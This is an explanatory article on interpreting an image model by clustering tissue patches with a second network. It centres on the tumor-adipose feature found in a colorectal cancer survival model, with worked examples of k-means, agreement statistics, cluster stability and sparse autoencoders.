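# Explaining an image model by clustering patches with a second model: how it is done and how far to trust it

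## What the method does and what it claims to show

Patch clustering is a way to find out which visual features a neural network responds to when it makes predictions from very large images. It suits networks whose developers supplied images and outcomes but didn't specify which features mattered. Researchers use a second network, trained separately to measure visual similarity, to sort small crops of the images into groups that look similar. They then check which groups the first network scores high or low, and ask experts to describe what the crops in those groups have in common.

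The example with the most follow-up is probably from cancer pathology. In *Interpretable survival prediction for colorectal cancer using deep learning*, Wulczyn, Steiner and colleagues (2021), from Google Health and the Medical University of Graz, built a network that predicts survival from microscope slides. They clustered patches and identified the tumor-adipose feature (TAF), which is tumor cells close to fat tissue.

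### Slides, patches and one label per patient

Pathologists examine a tumor as thin, stained slices on glass. A scanned slide measures roughly 100,000 by 100,000 pixels, according to an earlier study from the same group (Wulczyn, Steiner and colleagues, 2019, *Deep learning-based survival prediction for multiple cancer types using histopathology images*). Images of that size typically do not fit into the memory of the graphics processors that train neural networks (Brussee, Weijer and colleagues, 2025, *PathBench-MIL*), so developers cut each slide into patches, small square crops that a network can process one at a time. In the colorectal study, a patch was 256 pixels wide and covered about half a millimeter of tissue. A case, which includes all the slides from one patient's tumor specimen, can yield thousands of patches.

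One way to train on patches is to have pathologists outline the features of interest by hand. This takes hundreds to thousands of hours per prediction task and limits the network to patterns that somebody already knew to outline. The alternative, weak supervision, uses one label for the whole case, such as how long the patient survived, with no information about where the relevant tissue is on the slides or what it looks like. A network trained this way may learn a feature that no pathologist has described, but it won't provide a name for that feature.

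Most patches in a case may carry no useful information, so the 2019 study trained its model on random samples of them. If a fraction p of the patches is informative, the chance that n random patches include no informative ones is (1 − p)^n. The colorectal study used 16 random patches per case at each training step. If one patch in ten is informative, a sample of that size has about a 19% chance of missing them all, and the next step draws a new sample.

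The network turns each patch into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the patch in later calculations. *Deep learning-based H&E-derived risk scores in colorectal cancer* (Reitsam, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied a newer survival model that uses 2,048 numbers per patch. These numbers can be thought of as coordinates. Patches that the network treats as similar lie near each other, even though no single coordinate need mean anything to a person. Similarity depends on the training, so a network trained on survival and one trained on visual resemblance can place the same two patches quite differently.

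### The colorectal model

The Graz archive supplied cases of stage II and stage III colorectal cancer, the stages at which deciding on chemotherapy is often hardest. The team developed the model on 3,652 cases from 1984 to 2007, then validated it on two sets, one of 1,239 other cases from the same years and one of 738 cases from 2008 to 2013. The outcome was death from colorectal cancer specifically.

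The model predicted that outcome at five years with an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.70 in the first set and 0.69 in the second. The AUC is the probability that the model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient who died of the cancer within five years than to a randomly chosen patient who did not. This model therefore ranked about seven in ten such pairs correctly. Random guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect ranking would score 1.

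That accuracy is modest but still useful. Among stage II patients in the second set, 86% of the low-risk group had not died of the cancer after five years, compared with 57% of the high-risk group. Adding the model's score to nine standard clinical features raised the AUC by 0.055 in one validation set and 0.038 in the other. Both sets came from the same institution, so the second one tests whether the model works in later years but gives little evidence about other hospitals. The modest AUC also matters for interpretation because an explanation of this model covers its mistakes as well as its successes.

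The prediction runs in two stages. A tumor finder, which the team did train on pathologists' outlines, first marks the regions of each slide that contain tumor. (Only the survival stage is weakly supervised.) Patches from those regions then go into the prognostic network, the "first model" whose behavior needs explaining. Its parts are:

1. A stack of convolutional layers, which pass small filters over a patch to pick out local patterns and produce an embedding. Every patch goes through the same layers with the same weights.
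2. An average-pooling layer, which averages the embeddings of all the patches into one list of numbers for the case.
3. A Cox regression layer, which turns that list into a single risk score.

Cox regression, a standard method for survival data, models a patient's death rate at time t as H(t) = H₀(t) × exp(b₁x₁ + … + bₖxₖ), where H₀ is a baseline rate that all patients share, the x's are the patient's characteristics (here, the averaged numbers from the patches) and the b's are weights. For each death in the training data, the fitting procedure favors weights that give the patient who died a higher weighted sum than the others still under observation at that time, so patients who were alive at their last follow-up also contribute.

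This design makes the model easier to analyze than many others. If the last layer is a plain weighted sum, as in ordinary Cox regression, averaging before weighting gives the same result as weighting before averaging. A case's score is then the mean of the scores its patches would get on their own, so it makes sense to speak of a patch score. However, the network processes patches separately and discards their positions, so it cannot respond to how tissue is arranged over distances larger than a patch. It can still respond to smaller arrangements, such as tumor cells beside fat, which fit within half a millimeter.

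### Why a heatmap did not settle the matter

People usually start explaining an image model with a saliency map, a heatmap over the image that marks the pixels with the most influence on the output. The map shows where the influential region is but not which property of it matters. On a tissue slide, that property might be the shape of the cells, their spacing, the surrounding connective tissue or the color of the stain.

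*Show and Tell* (2025) distinguishes explanations that "show where" from explanations that "tell what". Earlier work on ordinary photographs had already found problems with explanations that only show where, such as saliency maps. *MACE* (2020) reports that these maps tended to highlight almost the entire object and looked nearly the same whichever class they were meant to explain. In an experiment in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), 50 people looked at saliency maps and judged which of two concepts, the picture or a caption, had mattered more to a model. They were right 52% of the time, and guessing would have given 50%. This was a single small test on a few object classes, but *ConEx* (2026) still describes many visual explanation methods as struggling to connect important pixels with meaningful concepts.

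The Google group had run into a version of this problem in pathology. In the 2019 study, Wulczyn and colleagues scored patches one by one, drew risk heatmaps and had two pathologists review patches from the top and bottom quarters of the scores. In their worked example, kidney cancer, the patches with the most extreme scores were mostly tumor, while fat, connective tissue and fragments tended to score in the middle. The pathologists found nothing more specific. Looking back on the colorectal project in *Learning from deep learning*, Wulczyn and Liu (2023) write that common interpretability techniques were hard to apply and gave no clear insights, but they do not say which techniques they tried.

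The question has since become more practical because, as Reitsam and colleagues note, commercial tools of this type are approaching clinical use. The ASCO Post's *Validation of Pathology-AI Integration Tool for Risk Stratification* describes a Dutch nationwide validation study of a model that combines pathology and AI. The model placed nearly half of the colon cancer patients in a low-risk group, which had favorable survival without chemotherapy. Doctors have good reason to ask what determines a score that may help decide who goes without chemotherapy.

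Clustering replaces the single heatmap with a collection of similar patches from many patients. Researchers pass patches through the second model to get embeddings, and an algorithm groups nearby embeddings into clusters. The researchers then compute the first model's average patch score for each cluster and test whether a case's cluster share, the percentage of its patches that fall in the cluster, correlates with its overall risk score. Pathologists look at exemplars, patches chosen to represent a cluster, and describe them without knowing how the first model scored them. Finally, researchers test whether other people can spot the feature in new patches and whether it is associated with survival. In the colorectal study, the cluster with the highest average score became TAF.

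### Four claims that are easy to run together

Four claims here need different evidence. The most basic is that the TAF cluster shows something recognizable. The other three are easy to run together: that patches in the cluster get high scores, that the model uses fat to predict death, and that fat beside a tumor is a bad sign for the patient.

1. The cluster is recognizable. People who have studied some examples should be able to pick out new members, in agreement with the algorithm and with each other.
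2. The first model's scores track it. In held-out cases, patches from the cluster should score consistently higher or lower than other patches, and a case's risk score should move with its cluster share.
3. The first model relies on it. Changing the feature in an image while leaving everything else alone should change the score.
4. It predicts outcomes in new patients. Among patients who played no part in the discovery, those with more of the feature should fare worse (or better), even after adjustment for known risk factors.

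The third claim is about faithfulness, which *MACE* defines as an explanation accurately representing the working of the model. Clustering alone does not establish this, because the second model formed the groups and was never trained on the survival data. A group may correlate with the first model's scores because both models respond to the same feature, or because the group's visible feature tends to occur alongside whatever the first model uses.

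This could happen with TAF. Fat near tumor cells can indicate that the tumor has grown deep into the bowel wall, and depth is already part of cancer staging. If the network responds to some other mark of deep tumors, such as the shape of the cells at the advancing edge, TAF patches would score high even if the fat itself made no difference. Wulczyn and colleagues considered the link with depth and found that TAF was still associated with survival among tumors of a single depth category. This is good evidence that TAF doesn't merely repeat the staging, which bears on the fourth claim, but it doesn't show which pixels drive the score.

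The fourth claim can also be true without the third. Pathologists defined a closely related feature, SARIFA, from their own observations. It consists of tumor cells touching fat cells with no connective tissue or inflammation in between. *Direct tumour–adipocyte contact / Stroma AReactive Invasion Front Area (TAC/SARIFA)*, a 2026 meta-analysis, describes substantial overlap between the two features. Contact between tumor and fat could therefore matter to patients regardless of what the 2021 network was doing.

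### The statistics behind the claims

Recognition is partly a matter of agreement between readers, but raw agreement overstates how well they agree, because two people who answer at random will still agree some of the time. Kappa corrects for this by dividing the achieved improvement over chance by the possible improvement. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* (Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix, 2025) gives an example in which two obstetricians classify 20 fetal heart traces as normal or abnormal and agree on 17, or 85%. Given how often each of them says "abnormal", they would agree 52% of the time by chance, so kappa is (0.85 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or 0.69. A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect.

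The same kappa can come from a different rate of raw agreement. In *Pathologist Validation of a Machine Learning–Derived Feature for Colon Cancer Risk Stratification*, L'Imperio, Wulczyn and colleagues (2023) had two pathologists score TAF in 258 new patients. The two agreed 90% of the time on whether it was widespread, which also gave a kappa of 0.69. Kappa corrects for chance agreement, and only about a quarter of the cases had widespread TAF, so readers who mostly answered "no" would often agree by chance.

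The main measure of tracking is R-squared, the fraction of the variation in one quantity that a regression on others accounts for. If the risk scores in a set of cases have a variance of 4, and predicting them from one cluster share leaves errors with a variance of 1, the regression accounts for three quarters of the variation and R-squared is 0.75. In the colorectal study, R-squared was 0.18 for the standard clinical features, while for the full set of clusters it was 0.73 and 0.80 in the two validation sets. These figures measure how well the regression predicts the model's scores, not how well it predicts survival. A high value also does not show that the model relies on the features in the regression.

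Researchers usually compare survival using a hazard ratio, which is the rate of death in one group divided by the rate in another. The ratio takes into account when deaths occur. *Methods to Analyze Time-to-Event Data* (Abd ElHafeez, D'Arrigo and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a toy trial in which one patient in five dies in each arm, after six months in the control arm and after a year in the treated arm. The proportions who die are equal, but the death rates are 0.25 per person-year in the control arm and 0.22 in the treated arm, a ratio of about 0.9 in favor of treatment. For TAF in the 258 new patients, the hazard ratio was 1.55 after adjustment for stage, meaning the death rate was 55% higher in patients with the feature.

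A ratio like that can mislead if there is a confounder, which is something linked to both the supposed risk factor and the outcome but not caused by the risk factor. Abd ElHafeez and colleagues imagine a group of kidney patients in which those with high levels of oxidized cholesterol have heart attacks at 5.4 times the rate of the others. Diabetes is more common among the high-cholesterol patients and also raises the risk of a heart attack. When the regression includes diabetes, the ratio falls to 2.5.

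With images, the confounder may have nothing to do with the patient's body. If a hospital bought a new scanner the same year it adopted a better treatment, patients whose scans had the new machine's color tint would tend to live longer. A network trained only on outcomes could give tinted scans lower risk scores, and its predictions would look accurate as long as the coincidence lasted. Adjusting for the scanner helps only if someone recorded which scanner made each image.

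## Choosing the second model and forming the clusters

Before clustering the patches, researchers must choose which network's embeddings to use. They can use a separate model's embeddings, which group patches if that model represents them similarly. Or they can use the first model's own activations, the numbers its inner layers produce for each patch. These group patches if the first model processes them similarly, whether or not a person would see the resemblance.

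Wulczyn and colleagues used a separate model trained on ordinary photographs, not tissue images, to distinguish similar images from dissimilar ones. The clusters have a good chance of making sense to people, but they can miss distinctions that affect the first model's scores. If the similarity model rates two kinds of tissue as alike but the first model gives them very different patch scores, they end up in one cluster with an average score between the two.

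Clustering the first model's own activations is less likely to hide such a difference, but it also guarantees some match between the clusters and the scores. If the colorectal model's last layer is a plain weighted sum, two patches with nearly the same embedding must get nearly the same score, so clusters of those embeddings would track the scores to some extent whatever the patches looked like. Clusters from a separate model need not track the scores, so the researchers learn something if they do.

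Researchers who work on general vision models have used both the explained model's own features and those of a separate network. Kowal, Wildes and Derpanis (2024), in *Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)*, argue that the explained model's features should be used even to divide images into regions, because regions cut by color may not correspond to anything the model encodes. Huang, Chen and Rudin (2022), in *SegDiscover*, cluster with a separate network that learned from images without labels, citing earlier evidence that networks trained to classify can produce impure concepts (groups of image regions that share a meaning). Their method also lets a user swap in another network to see how that one organizes images.

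### ACE: clustering with the first model's own activations

The standard method of this kind is ACE (Automated Concept-based Explanation), which Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*. It explains one class of an image classifier at a time, such as "police van". They applied it to 100 of the 1,000 classes of Inception-V3, a widely used classifier of photographs. The procedure has six steps:

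1. Segment. Take 50 images of the class and cut each one into regions of similar color. Do this three times, into 15, 50 and 80 regions, so as to catch whole objects as well as parts and textures.
2. Resize. Scale each region to the classifier's input size and fill the space around it with gray.
3. Embed. Pass each region through the classifier and record the activations of one layer. Earlier layers are better at matching colors and textures, and later ones at matching objects. Ghorbani and colleagues picked a late layer as the best compromise.
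4. Cluster. Group the embeddings with k-means, using 25 clusters.
5. Drop outliers. Keep the 40 regions nearest to each centroid, and discard clusters that have few members or come from only a few images.
6. Score importance. Estimate how often a small push of the classifier's activations toward the cluster would raise the score for the class.

Three rounds of segmentation give up to 145 regions per image, or 7,250 per class, and the fifth step keeps at most 1,000 of them (25 clusters of 40). ACE therefore describes the typical members of each cluster and ignores the rest. The colorectal study couldn't discard patches this way, because a cluster's share of the tumor only makes sense if every tumor patch belongs to some cluster. Its clusters are messier as a result, and Wulczyn and colleagues acknowledge that a randomly drawn member of the TAF cluster may not show the feature at all.

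Most ACE clusters made sense to the people who looked at them, but Ghorbani and colleagues found that a few were incoherent, though never among a class's five most important. Others looked like duplicates. For example, ACE split wavy, calm and shiny sea into three concepts, and it was unclear whether the classifier represents them differently. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) adds that the filler around each region can bias the concepts. This problem is specific to ACE's irregular regions, since square patches from a slide need no filler.

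### How k-means works

Both ACE and the colorectal study form their clusters with k-means. The user supplies the embeddings x₁, …, xₙ and a number of clusters, k. The algorithm looks for k centroids μ₁, …, μₖ, and an assignment c(i) of each embedding to one of them, that make this total as small as possible:

J = Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − μ_c(i)‖²

Each term is the squared distance from an embedding to its centroid, which is the sum of the squared differences over all coordinates. Checking every possible grouping would take far too long, so the algorithm starts from k provisional centroids and alternates between two steps:

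1. Assign each embedding to the nearest centroid.
2. Move each centroid to the average of the embeddings assigned to it.

Neither step can increase J. The algorithm stops when an assignment step changes nothing.

Suppose four patches have the two-dimensional embeddings A = (1, 1), B = (2, 1), C = (5, 4) and D = (6, 4), and k is 2. The starting centroids are A and B, a poor choice because both are on the same side of the data.

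| Step | Centroids | Groups | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assign | (1, 1) and (2, 1) | A; B, C, D | 43 |
| Move | (1, 1) and (4.33, 3) | A; B, C, D | 14.7 |
| Assign | (1, 1) and (4.33, 3) | A, B; C, D | 6.2 |
| Move | (1.5, 1) and (5.5, 4) | A, B; C, D | 1 |

Repeating the assignment step doesn't change the groups, so the algorithm stops. A new patch at (5, 3) would join C and D, because its squared distance is 1.25 to their centroid and 16.25 to the other. The colorectal study used the same method for its validation cases, assigning each new patch to the nearest of the fixed centroids computed from training patches.

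Because J adds up squared distances, k-means favors compact groups of similar width, but real visual categories may not have that shape. Huang and colleagues show with simulated data that k-means can fail when some categories are spread out and others are tight. They first run k-means with many more clusters than they want, then merge the centroids with spectral clustering, which joins points connected through chains of close neighbors and so can follow irregular shapes. Applying spectral clustering directly to 100,000 patches would mean comparing about 5 billion pairs, rather than the 19,900 pairs among 200 centroids.

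### Choosing the number of clusters

Wulczyn and colleagues clustered a sample of 100,000 tumor-containing patches from the training cases, setting the number of clusters, k, to 10, 25, 50, 100, 200, 300, 400 and 500. They judged each value by how well the best subset of ten clusters predicted the first model's risk scores on the tuning set, a group of cases set aside for design decisions. The best value was 200, which gave an average of 500 sampled patches per cluster.

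Limiting the subset to ten clusters makes the comparison between values of k fairer, because a regression on 500 cluster shares can fit the scores more closely than a regression on 10, even if the extra clusters are meaningless. A larger k still gives more clusters to choose the ten from, but values above 200 didn't do better, so the chosen k wasn't simply the largest one tested.

The common alternative is to choose k by eye, looking through the clusters at several values and stopping when they seem clean. This is quick and tends to give clusters that people can name. But another team can't repeat the judgment exactly, and a reviewer may well prefer whichever value shows the features they expected. ACE's choice seems closer to this method. Ghorbani and colleagues tried three clustering algorithms and report that k-means with 25 clusters, followed by the trimming, gave the best results, but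 they give no numerical criterion.

A numerical score can replace visual judgment without involving the first model. The silhouette score, which Kowal and colleagues use to decide how many regions to cut an image into, compares each item's average distance to its own group with its average distance to the nearest other group. It rewards clean separation, but not a visually slight split that matters to the first model. The tuning-set criterion does reward such splits, so it suits the purpose here better, though some of the resulting clusters may be hard to tell apart. Two of the ten clusters that the colorectal study selected show intermediate-grade tumor with irregular tubules, and their descriptions differ mainly in the surrounding tissue and immune cells.

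### The same recipe applied to lymph nodes

A second study from Google Health and Graz, this time with Stanford University, gives some idea of how much depends on the second model. In *Predicting lymph node metastasis from primary tumor histology and clinicopathologic factors*, Krogue, Azizi and colleagues (2023) tried to predict from the primary tumor whether a colorectal cancer had spread to the lymph nodes. They had no first model to explain, so they put the cluster shares directly into a logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes. The clusters therefore had to predict the patient's condition instead of another network's scores.

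The team drew 64 patches from each training case, 113,984 in all, and clustered their embeddings with k-means. They tried k at 10, 25, 50, 100 and 200 and chose 200, the largest, so a higher value might have done even better. The regression began with six known variables: age, sex, tumor grade, depth of invasion, and invasion of lymphatic vessels and of veins. Each round then added the cluster that most improved the AUC (also called AUROC). After five clusters, adding more improved it little.

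When the team selected clusters without starting from the known variables, the chosen clusters added nothing to those variables in the Stanford cases. This is probably because the procedure then picked clusters that stand in for grade or depth, which the pathology report already covers.

The main analysis used Graph-RISE, a similarity network trained on photographs. The team repeated it with two other encoders, which are networks that turn images into embeddings. BiT was trained on labeled photographs, and SimCLR was trained without labels on tumor slides from The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a public archive. All three encoders gave similar predictive results. The Graph-RISE cluster most strongly associated with spread showed mostly fat and inflammatory cells, with a few tumor cells. With each of the other two encoders, one of the two most predictive clusters was also mostly fat.

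This is good evidence that the fat cluster isn't a quirk of one encoder. It's weaker evidence about fat as an independent predictor, because the encoders all saw the same patients. When the regression included everything at once, two of the five Graph-RISE clusters were statistically significant in each validation set, but not the same two:

| Cluster | Odds ratio, later Graz cases | Odds ratio, Stanford stage II and III |
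|---|---|---|
| 1: fat and inflammation | 1.88 (1.33 to 2.68) | 1.31 (0.47 to 3.64) |
| 3: moderately differentiated tumor | 2.18 (1.48 to 3.21) | 1.64 (1.18 to 2.27) |
| 4: high-grade tumor, little stroma | 0.80 (0.60 to 1.07) | 0.62 (0.44 to 0.88) |

An odds ratio above 1 means that a higher cluster share goes with higher odds of spread, and the brackets give 95% confidence intervals. Only cluster 3 was significant in both sets, and clusters 2 and 5 were significant in neither. The fat cluster recurred reliably across encoders, but its interval at Stanford runs from a strong protective association to a strong harmful one.

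Adding the five clusters to the six known variables raised the AUROC from 0.716 to 0.740 in these Stanford cases. The 95% interval for the gain ran from −0.001 to about 0.05, which just includes zero. In the later Graz cases the gain was 0.048, with an interval entirely above zero. The planned main test compared how well the regression fits with and without the clusters, and the difference was strongly significant at Stanford (p = 0.00032). But that test refits the weights on the Stanford patients. The AUROC figures use weights fixed beforehand, which is closer to how people would use the model. By that measure, the benefit at a new hospital is small and somewhat uncertain.

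Encoders are not interchangeable, even if three of them gave similar results. *HistoFID* (2026) compared six encoders and found that the difference between two collections of slides was 16 to 17 times the difference within one collection for three of them, and 7 to 8 times for the other three. The encoders also differed in how much a tile's embedding changed when the tile was rotated by 90 degrees. Tissue on a slide has no correct orientation, so an encoder that is sensitive to rotation can split one feature into several clusters just because the patches are turned differently. In *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), a test on nine prostate slides, some encoders grouped patches by slide much more strongly than others, and a cluster confined to one slide is weak evidence about patients in general. Researchers can run checks like these on an encoder before clustering.

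### What patch size, magnification and k let through

The two colorectal studies also divided their slides into patches of different sizes. Wulczyn and colleagues used patches 512 micrometers wide at 5× magnification, or 2 micrometers per pixel. Krogue and colleagues used patches 289 micrometers wide at 10×, or 1 micrometer per pixel. The smaller patches cover about a third of the area at twice the resolution.

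These choices limit which features can appear. A pattern wider than the patch never appears whole, and one finer than a pixel doesn't appear at all. A wide patch is also more likely to mix tissues. Tumor and nearby fat may fall within one 512-micrometer patch but in two separate 289-micrometer patches. This may partly explain why TAF shows clusters of tumor cells beside fat while the lymph node cluster is mostly fat with occasional tumor cells, although the studies also predicted different outcomes. ACE partly avoids the problem by segmenting each image repeatedly to find features at three sizes.

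The number of clusters, k, has a similar effect. With a small k, a rare feature tends to be absorbed into a larger group, because a few hundred badly placed patches out of 100,000 add little to J. With a large k, common features split into near-duplicates, each with a smaller cluster share and so a weaker association. Neither result is wrong, but the most important cluster at k = 25 can represent something quite different from the most important cluster at k = 200.

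The choice of patches to cluster also matters. *Cross-Domain Validation of a Resection-Trained Self-Supervised Model on Multicentre Mesothelioma Biopsies* (2025) describes a team that had clusters from surgical specimens of mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining around the lungs. For small biopsies, the team kept the encoder but clustered again from scratch to capture what biopsies in particular look like. As a result, the new clusters have no automatic counterparts in the old set.

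### Testing stability by reclustering

k-means usually begins from random centroids, and the start can change the answer. Take four patches at (0, 0), (0, 2), (5, 0) and (5, 2), and imagine that the first coordinate rises with the amount of fat and the second with the darkness of the stain. Starting from (0, 0) and (5, 2), k-means separates the patches by fat and finishes with J = 4. Starting from (0, 0) and (0, 2), it separates them by stain and finishes with J = 25. Neither step can improve on that second grouping, so the algorithm stops there.

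Software usually runs the clustering from several random starts and keeps the result with the lowest J, which would solve this toy case. But with thousands of patches and 200 clusters, different groupings may have nearly the same J. Repeating the clustering with new random seeds (the numbers that determine the random start) and comparing the assignments directly tests how much the clusters depend on the start.

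One measure for this is the adjusted Rand index (ARI), which counts the pairs of patches that both runs put in the same cluster and, like kappa, corrects for chance: (observed − expected) / (maximum − expected). Identical groupings score 1 and unrelated ones about 0. In the toy case, each run puts two of the six possible pairs together, with none in common. The expected overlap is 2 × 2 / 6, or 0.67, and the maximum is 2, so the ARI is (0 − 0.67) / (2 − 0.67), or −0.5.

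Discarding outliers can inflate the ARI. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026), which clusters written descriptions of AI agents instead of images, reports an average ARI of 0.969 between runs with different seeds, counting only items that were assigned to a cluster in both runs. The average was 0.705 when items left unclustered in either run were included. An ACE-style analysis that keeps only the 40 regions nearest each cluster's center could easily get an inflated score for the same reason.

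The ARI also describes the clustering as a whole, but an explanation often depends on a single cluster. To check a single cluster, researchers can pair the clusters of two runs with Hungarian matching, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the greatest total overlap. *Failed Reasoning Traces Tell You What Is Fixable* (2026), a study of language models, used this method with 50 random restarts at k = 4. In 42 of the restarts, the cluster that held most of a separate test group was the same as in the original analysis. For a cluster like TAF, a natural measure of overlap is the number of patches in both versions divided by the number in either. If two runs each put 500 patches in the matched cluster and share 400, the overlap is 400 / 600, or 0.67.

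The same comparison works after changing the encoder, k or the sample of cases, and these are harder tests than changing the seed. *Mitigating Batch Effects in Histopathology via Language-Mediated Robust Embedding Generation* (2026) cites earlier work in which clusters within a single slide were stable across encoders and for k between 10 and 25. This is reassuring, but clustering a single slide is much easier than finding 200 clusters across thousands of patients. The evidence that the TAF cluster is stable is indirect. Wulczyn and colleagues regenerated TAF patches using centroids found in the second validation set and got similar results, and the lymph node study found a related fat cluster with three encoders.

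Some published stability figures are weaker evidence than they seem. *CPG-PAD* (2026), on detecting fake faces shown to a camera, compared the visual concepts it found under three settings. The average similarity was 97.1% for the top five concepts and 84.4% for all fifteen, against 5.5% for a random baseline. But its algorithm always begins from the same starting point, so repeating the runs with different seeds added no variation. The figures show robustness to one setting but don't measure the effect of a random start.

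### Letting one patch carry several features

k-means puts every patch in exactly one cluster, even if the patch contains tumor, fat and inflammation. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) drop that restriction. An SAE is a small network that rewrites an embedding as a combination of a few features from a long list, or dictionary. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, show that k-means and SAEs are versions of the same problem. Both approximate each embedding as a weighted sum of dictionary entries. In k-means exactly one weight is 1 and the rest are 0, whereas an SAE allows several nonzero weights of any positive size.

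Suppose the dictionary has entries (1, 0) for fat and (0, 1) for inflammation. A patch at (0.8, 0.6) has some of both, and an SAE can represent it exactly as 0.8 of the first plus 0.6 of the second. k-means can only assign it to fat, the nearer entry, which loses the inflammation and leaves a squared error of 0.2² + 0.6² = 0.40.

*SCALE* (2026) uses a typical design for pathology. A first layer turns a patch embedding x of 1,536 numbers into a code z of 12,288 numbers, with any negative values set to zero. A second layer turns z back into an approximation x̂. Training minimizes ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σⱼ zⱼ, averaged over patches. The first term penalizes reconstruction error and the second penalizes active features, so most of the code stays at zero. λ plays a similar role to k. A higher λ means fewer active features per patch and a rougher reconstruction. All 12,288 features are then candidates for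 a name, far more than pathologists could review one by one.

Cluster share also needs a replacement, since each patch no longer belongs to a single group. *EXPOSE* (Witte, Lennartz and colleagues, 2026) averages each feature's activation over all the patches in a tissue sample and uses the averages to predict relapse of prostate cancer, though some of its features turned out to identify the scanner. A few features may be enough for many predictions. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (Wesp, Holland and colleagues, 2026) recovered up to 87.8% of the original embeddings' performance on later tasks with ten features.

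The main weakness of SAEs is instability. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on a language model and changed only the random seed. For an SAE with 131,000 features, just 30% of the features were shared across seeds. Fel and colleagues found similar instability in vision models. They paired up the dictionary entries from four runs and measured the average cosine similarity of the pairs, which is 1 for entries that point in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. For a common type of SAE trained on DINOv2, a general-purpose image model, the average was 0.54.

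Later results suggest that the unstable features matter less than the stable ones. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on the language model GPT-2 and measured how often each feature reappeared across runs, counting a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 as a match. The average rate was about 75%, but most features reappeared in nearly every run or in almost none. Removing stable features damaged the reconstruction and the language model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable features also covered much the same region of the embedding space in each run, but each SAE divided that region differently. If this carries over to pathology, it would be sensible to train several SAEs and name only the features that keep reappearing. A single seed isn't a good guide, since *A Geometric View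 for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) found that the seed can substantially change how well an SAE learns a concept, although overall trends held across ten seeds.

Another remedy is to restrict the dictionary. Fel and colleagues require each entry to be close to a weighted average of real data points, which they summarize with 32,000 k-means centroids. This raised stability on DINOv2 from 0.54 to 0.93 with almost no loss of reconstruction accuracy. They also made collages of four objects each and tested whether every object got its own dictionary entry. On DINOv2's embeddings, accuracy was 0.77 for k-means, 0.81 for the ordinary SAE and about 0.95 for the restricted versions. The first two scores are less impressive than they look, because with 9 to 20 possible objects and four in each picture, always answering "absent" would be right 56% to 80% of the time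 if the objects were equally common. Allowing several features per image therefore helped only a little until the dictionary was also restricted.

Zafeiriou, Kallipolitis and Maglogiannis (2026) report the most detailed pathology result, on prostate cancer, in *Transferable Named Sparse Features for Morphology-based Gleason Grading*. Their SAE has 2,048 features, about 48 of which are active at a time, and it describes squares of tissue only 32 micrometers wide. They then trained it further on pathologists' outlines of growth patterns, which attached names to 69 features. Across seven training runs, three with independently trained SAEs, five of the six maps built from these features kept almost the same accuracy, with AUROCs that varied by less than 0.01. The outlines pull every run toward the same patterns, so this consistency is weaker evidence about features that an SAE finds without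 labels. The sixth map, for comedonecrosis (dead tissue inside tumor glands), used only five features, and its AUROC ranged from 0.719 to 0.860 across runs.

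## Measuring how the clusters relate to the first model's predictions

Clusters from a separate similarity model may have little to do with the first model's predictions, so researchers have to check. Wulczyn and colleagues averaged the patch scores in each cluster, then tested how well the share of a case's patches in each cluster accounts for the case's overall risk score. Since the first measurement is about patches and the second is about whole cases, a cluster can be closely related to the predictions by one measure but not the other.

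### Average patch scores

The cluster averages come from about 2.6 million patches in the first validation set. For comparison, pathologists marked up 161 slides from the second set, outlining polyps as well as features that earlier research had linked to poor survival. This gave another 87,325 patches to score.

| Patches | How the team found them | Average score | Middle half of scores |
|---|---|---|---|
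| TAF | Clustering | 2.76 | 1.66 to 3.74 |
| Cluster 139: mostly stroma, some tumor | Clustering | 0.97 | 0.40 to 1.61 |
| Cluster 96: small groups of high-grade tumor cells | Clustering | 0.74 | 0.13 to 1.42 |
| Cluster 144: low-grade tumor forming tubules | Clustering | −0.87 | −1.38 to −0.35 |
| Lymphovascular invasion | Outlining | 1.03 | 0.09 to 1.82 |
| Perineural invasion | Outlining | 0.75 | −0.18 to 1.68 |
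| Budding at the tumor's edge | Outlining | 0.10 | −0.96 to 0.94 |
| Other tumor | Outlining | −0.46 | −1.36 to 0.25 |
| Polyp | Outlining | −0.86 | −1.57 to −0.24 |

TAF had the highest average of all 200 clusters, and the next highest was 0.97. Among the known features, lymphovascular invasion (tumor cells inside lymph or blood vessels) scored highest. About three quarters of TAF patches scored above 1.66, compared with roughly a quarter of the lymphovascular patches.

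The team resampled whole slides and recalculated the averages each time, because patches from one slide tend to resemble each other and treating millions of them as independent would make the averages look far too precise. The resulting 95% intervals were 2.59 to 2.93 for TAF and 0.33 to 1.95 for lymphovascular invasion. The second interval is wide, but it lies well below the first.

This is strong evidence that the model scores TAF patches unusually high, but weaker evidence that TAF affects its scores more than lymphovascular invasion does. An invaded vessel can be tiny, so most of a half-millimeter patch around it may show something else, whereas the patches in the TAF cluster look alike as a whole. The pathologists who drew the outlines also had no specialist training in gastrointestinal disease and may have missed or mislabeled some examples.

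### Predicting case scores from cluster shares

A cluster can have an extreme average and still barely affect any patient's risk score, for example if it makes up only a thousandth of every tumor. The second measurement therefore uses linear regression to predict each case's risk score from its cluster shares. The team ran a similar regression on the nine clinical features to see how well the information in standard pathology reports already predicted the score.

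| Predictors | R-squared, first validation set (1,239 cases) | R-squared, second validation set (738 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Nine clinical features | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Ten selected clusters | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| All 200 clusters | 0.73 | 0.80 |

Among the clinical features, depth of invasion and spread to lymph nodes were most strongly associated with the score. Together, the clinical features accounted for less than a fifth of the variation in the score, while the ten clusters accounted for over half.

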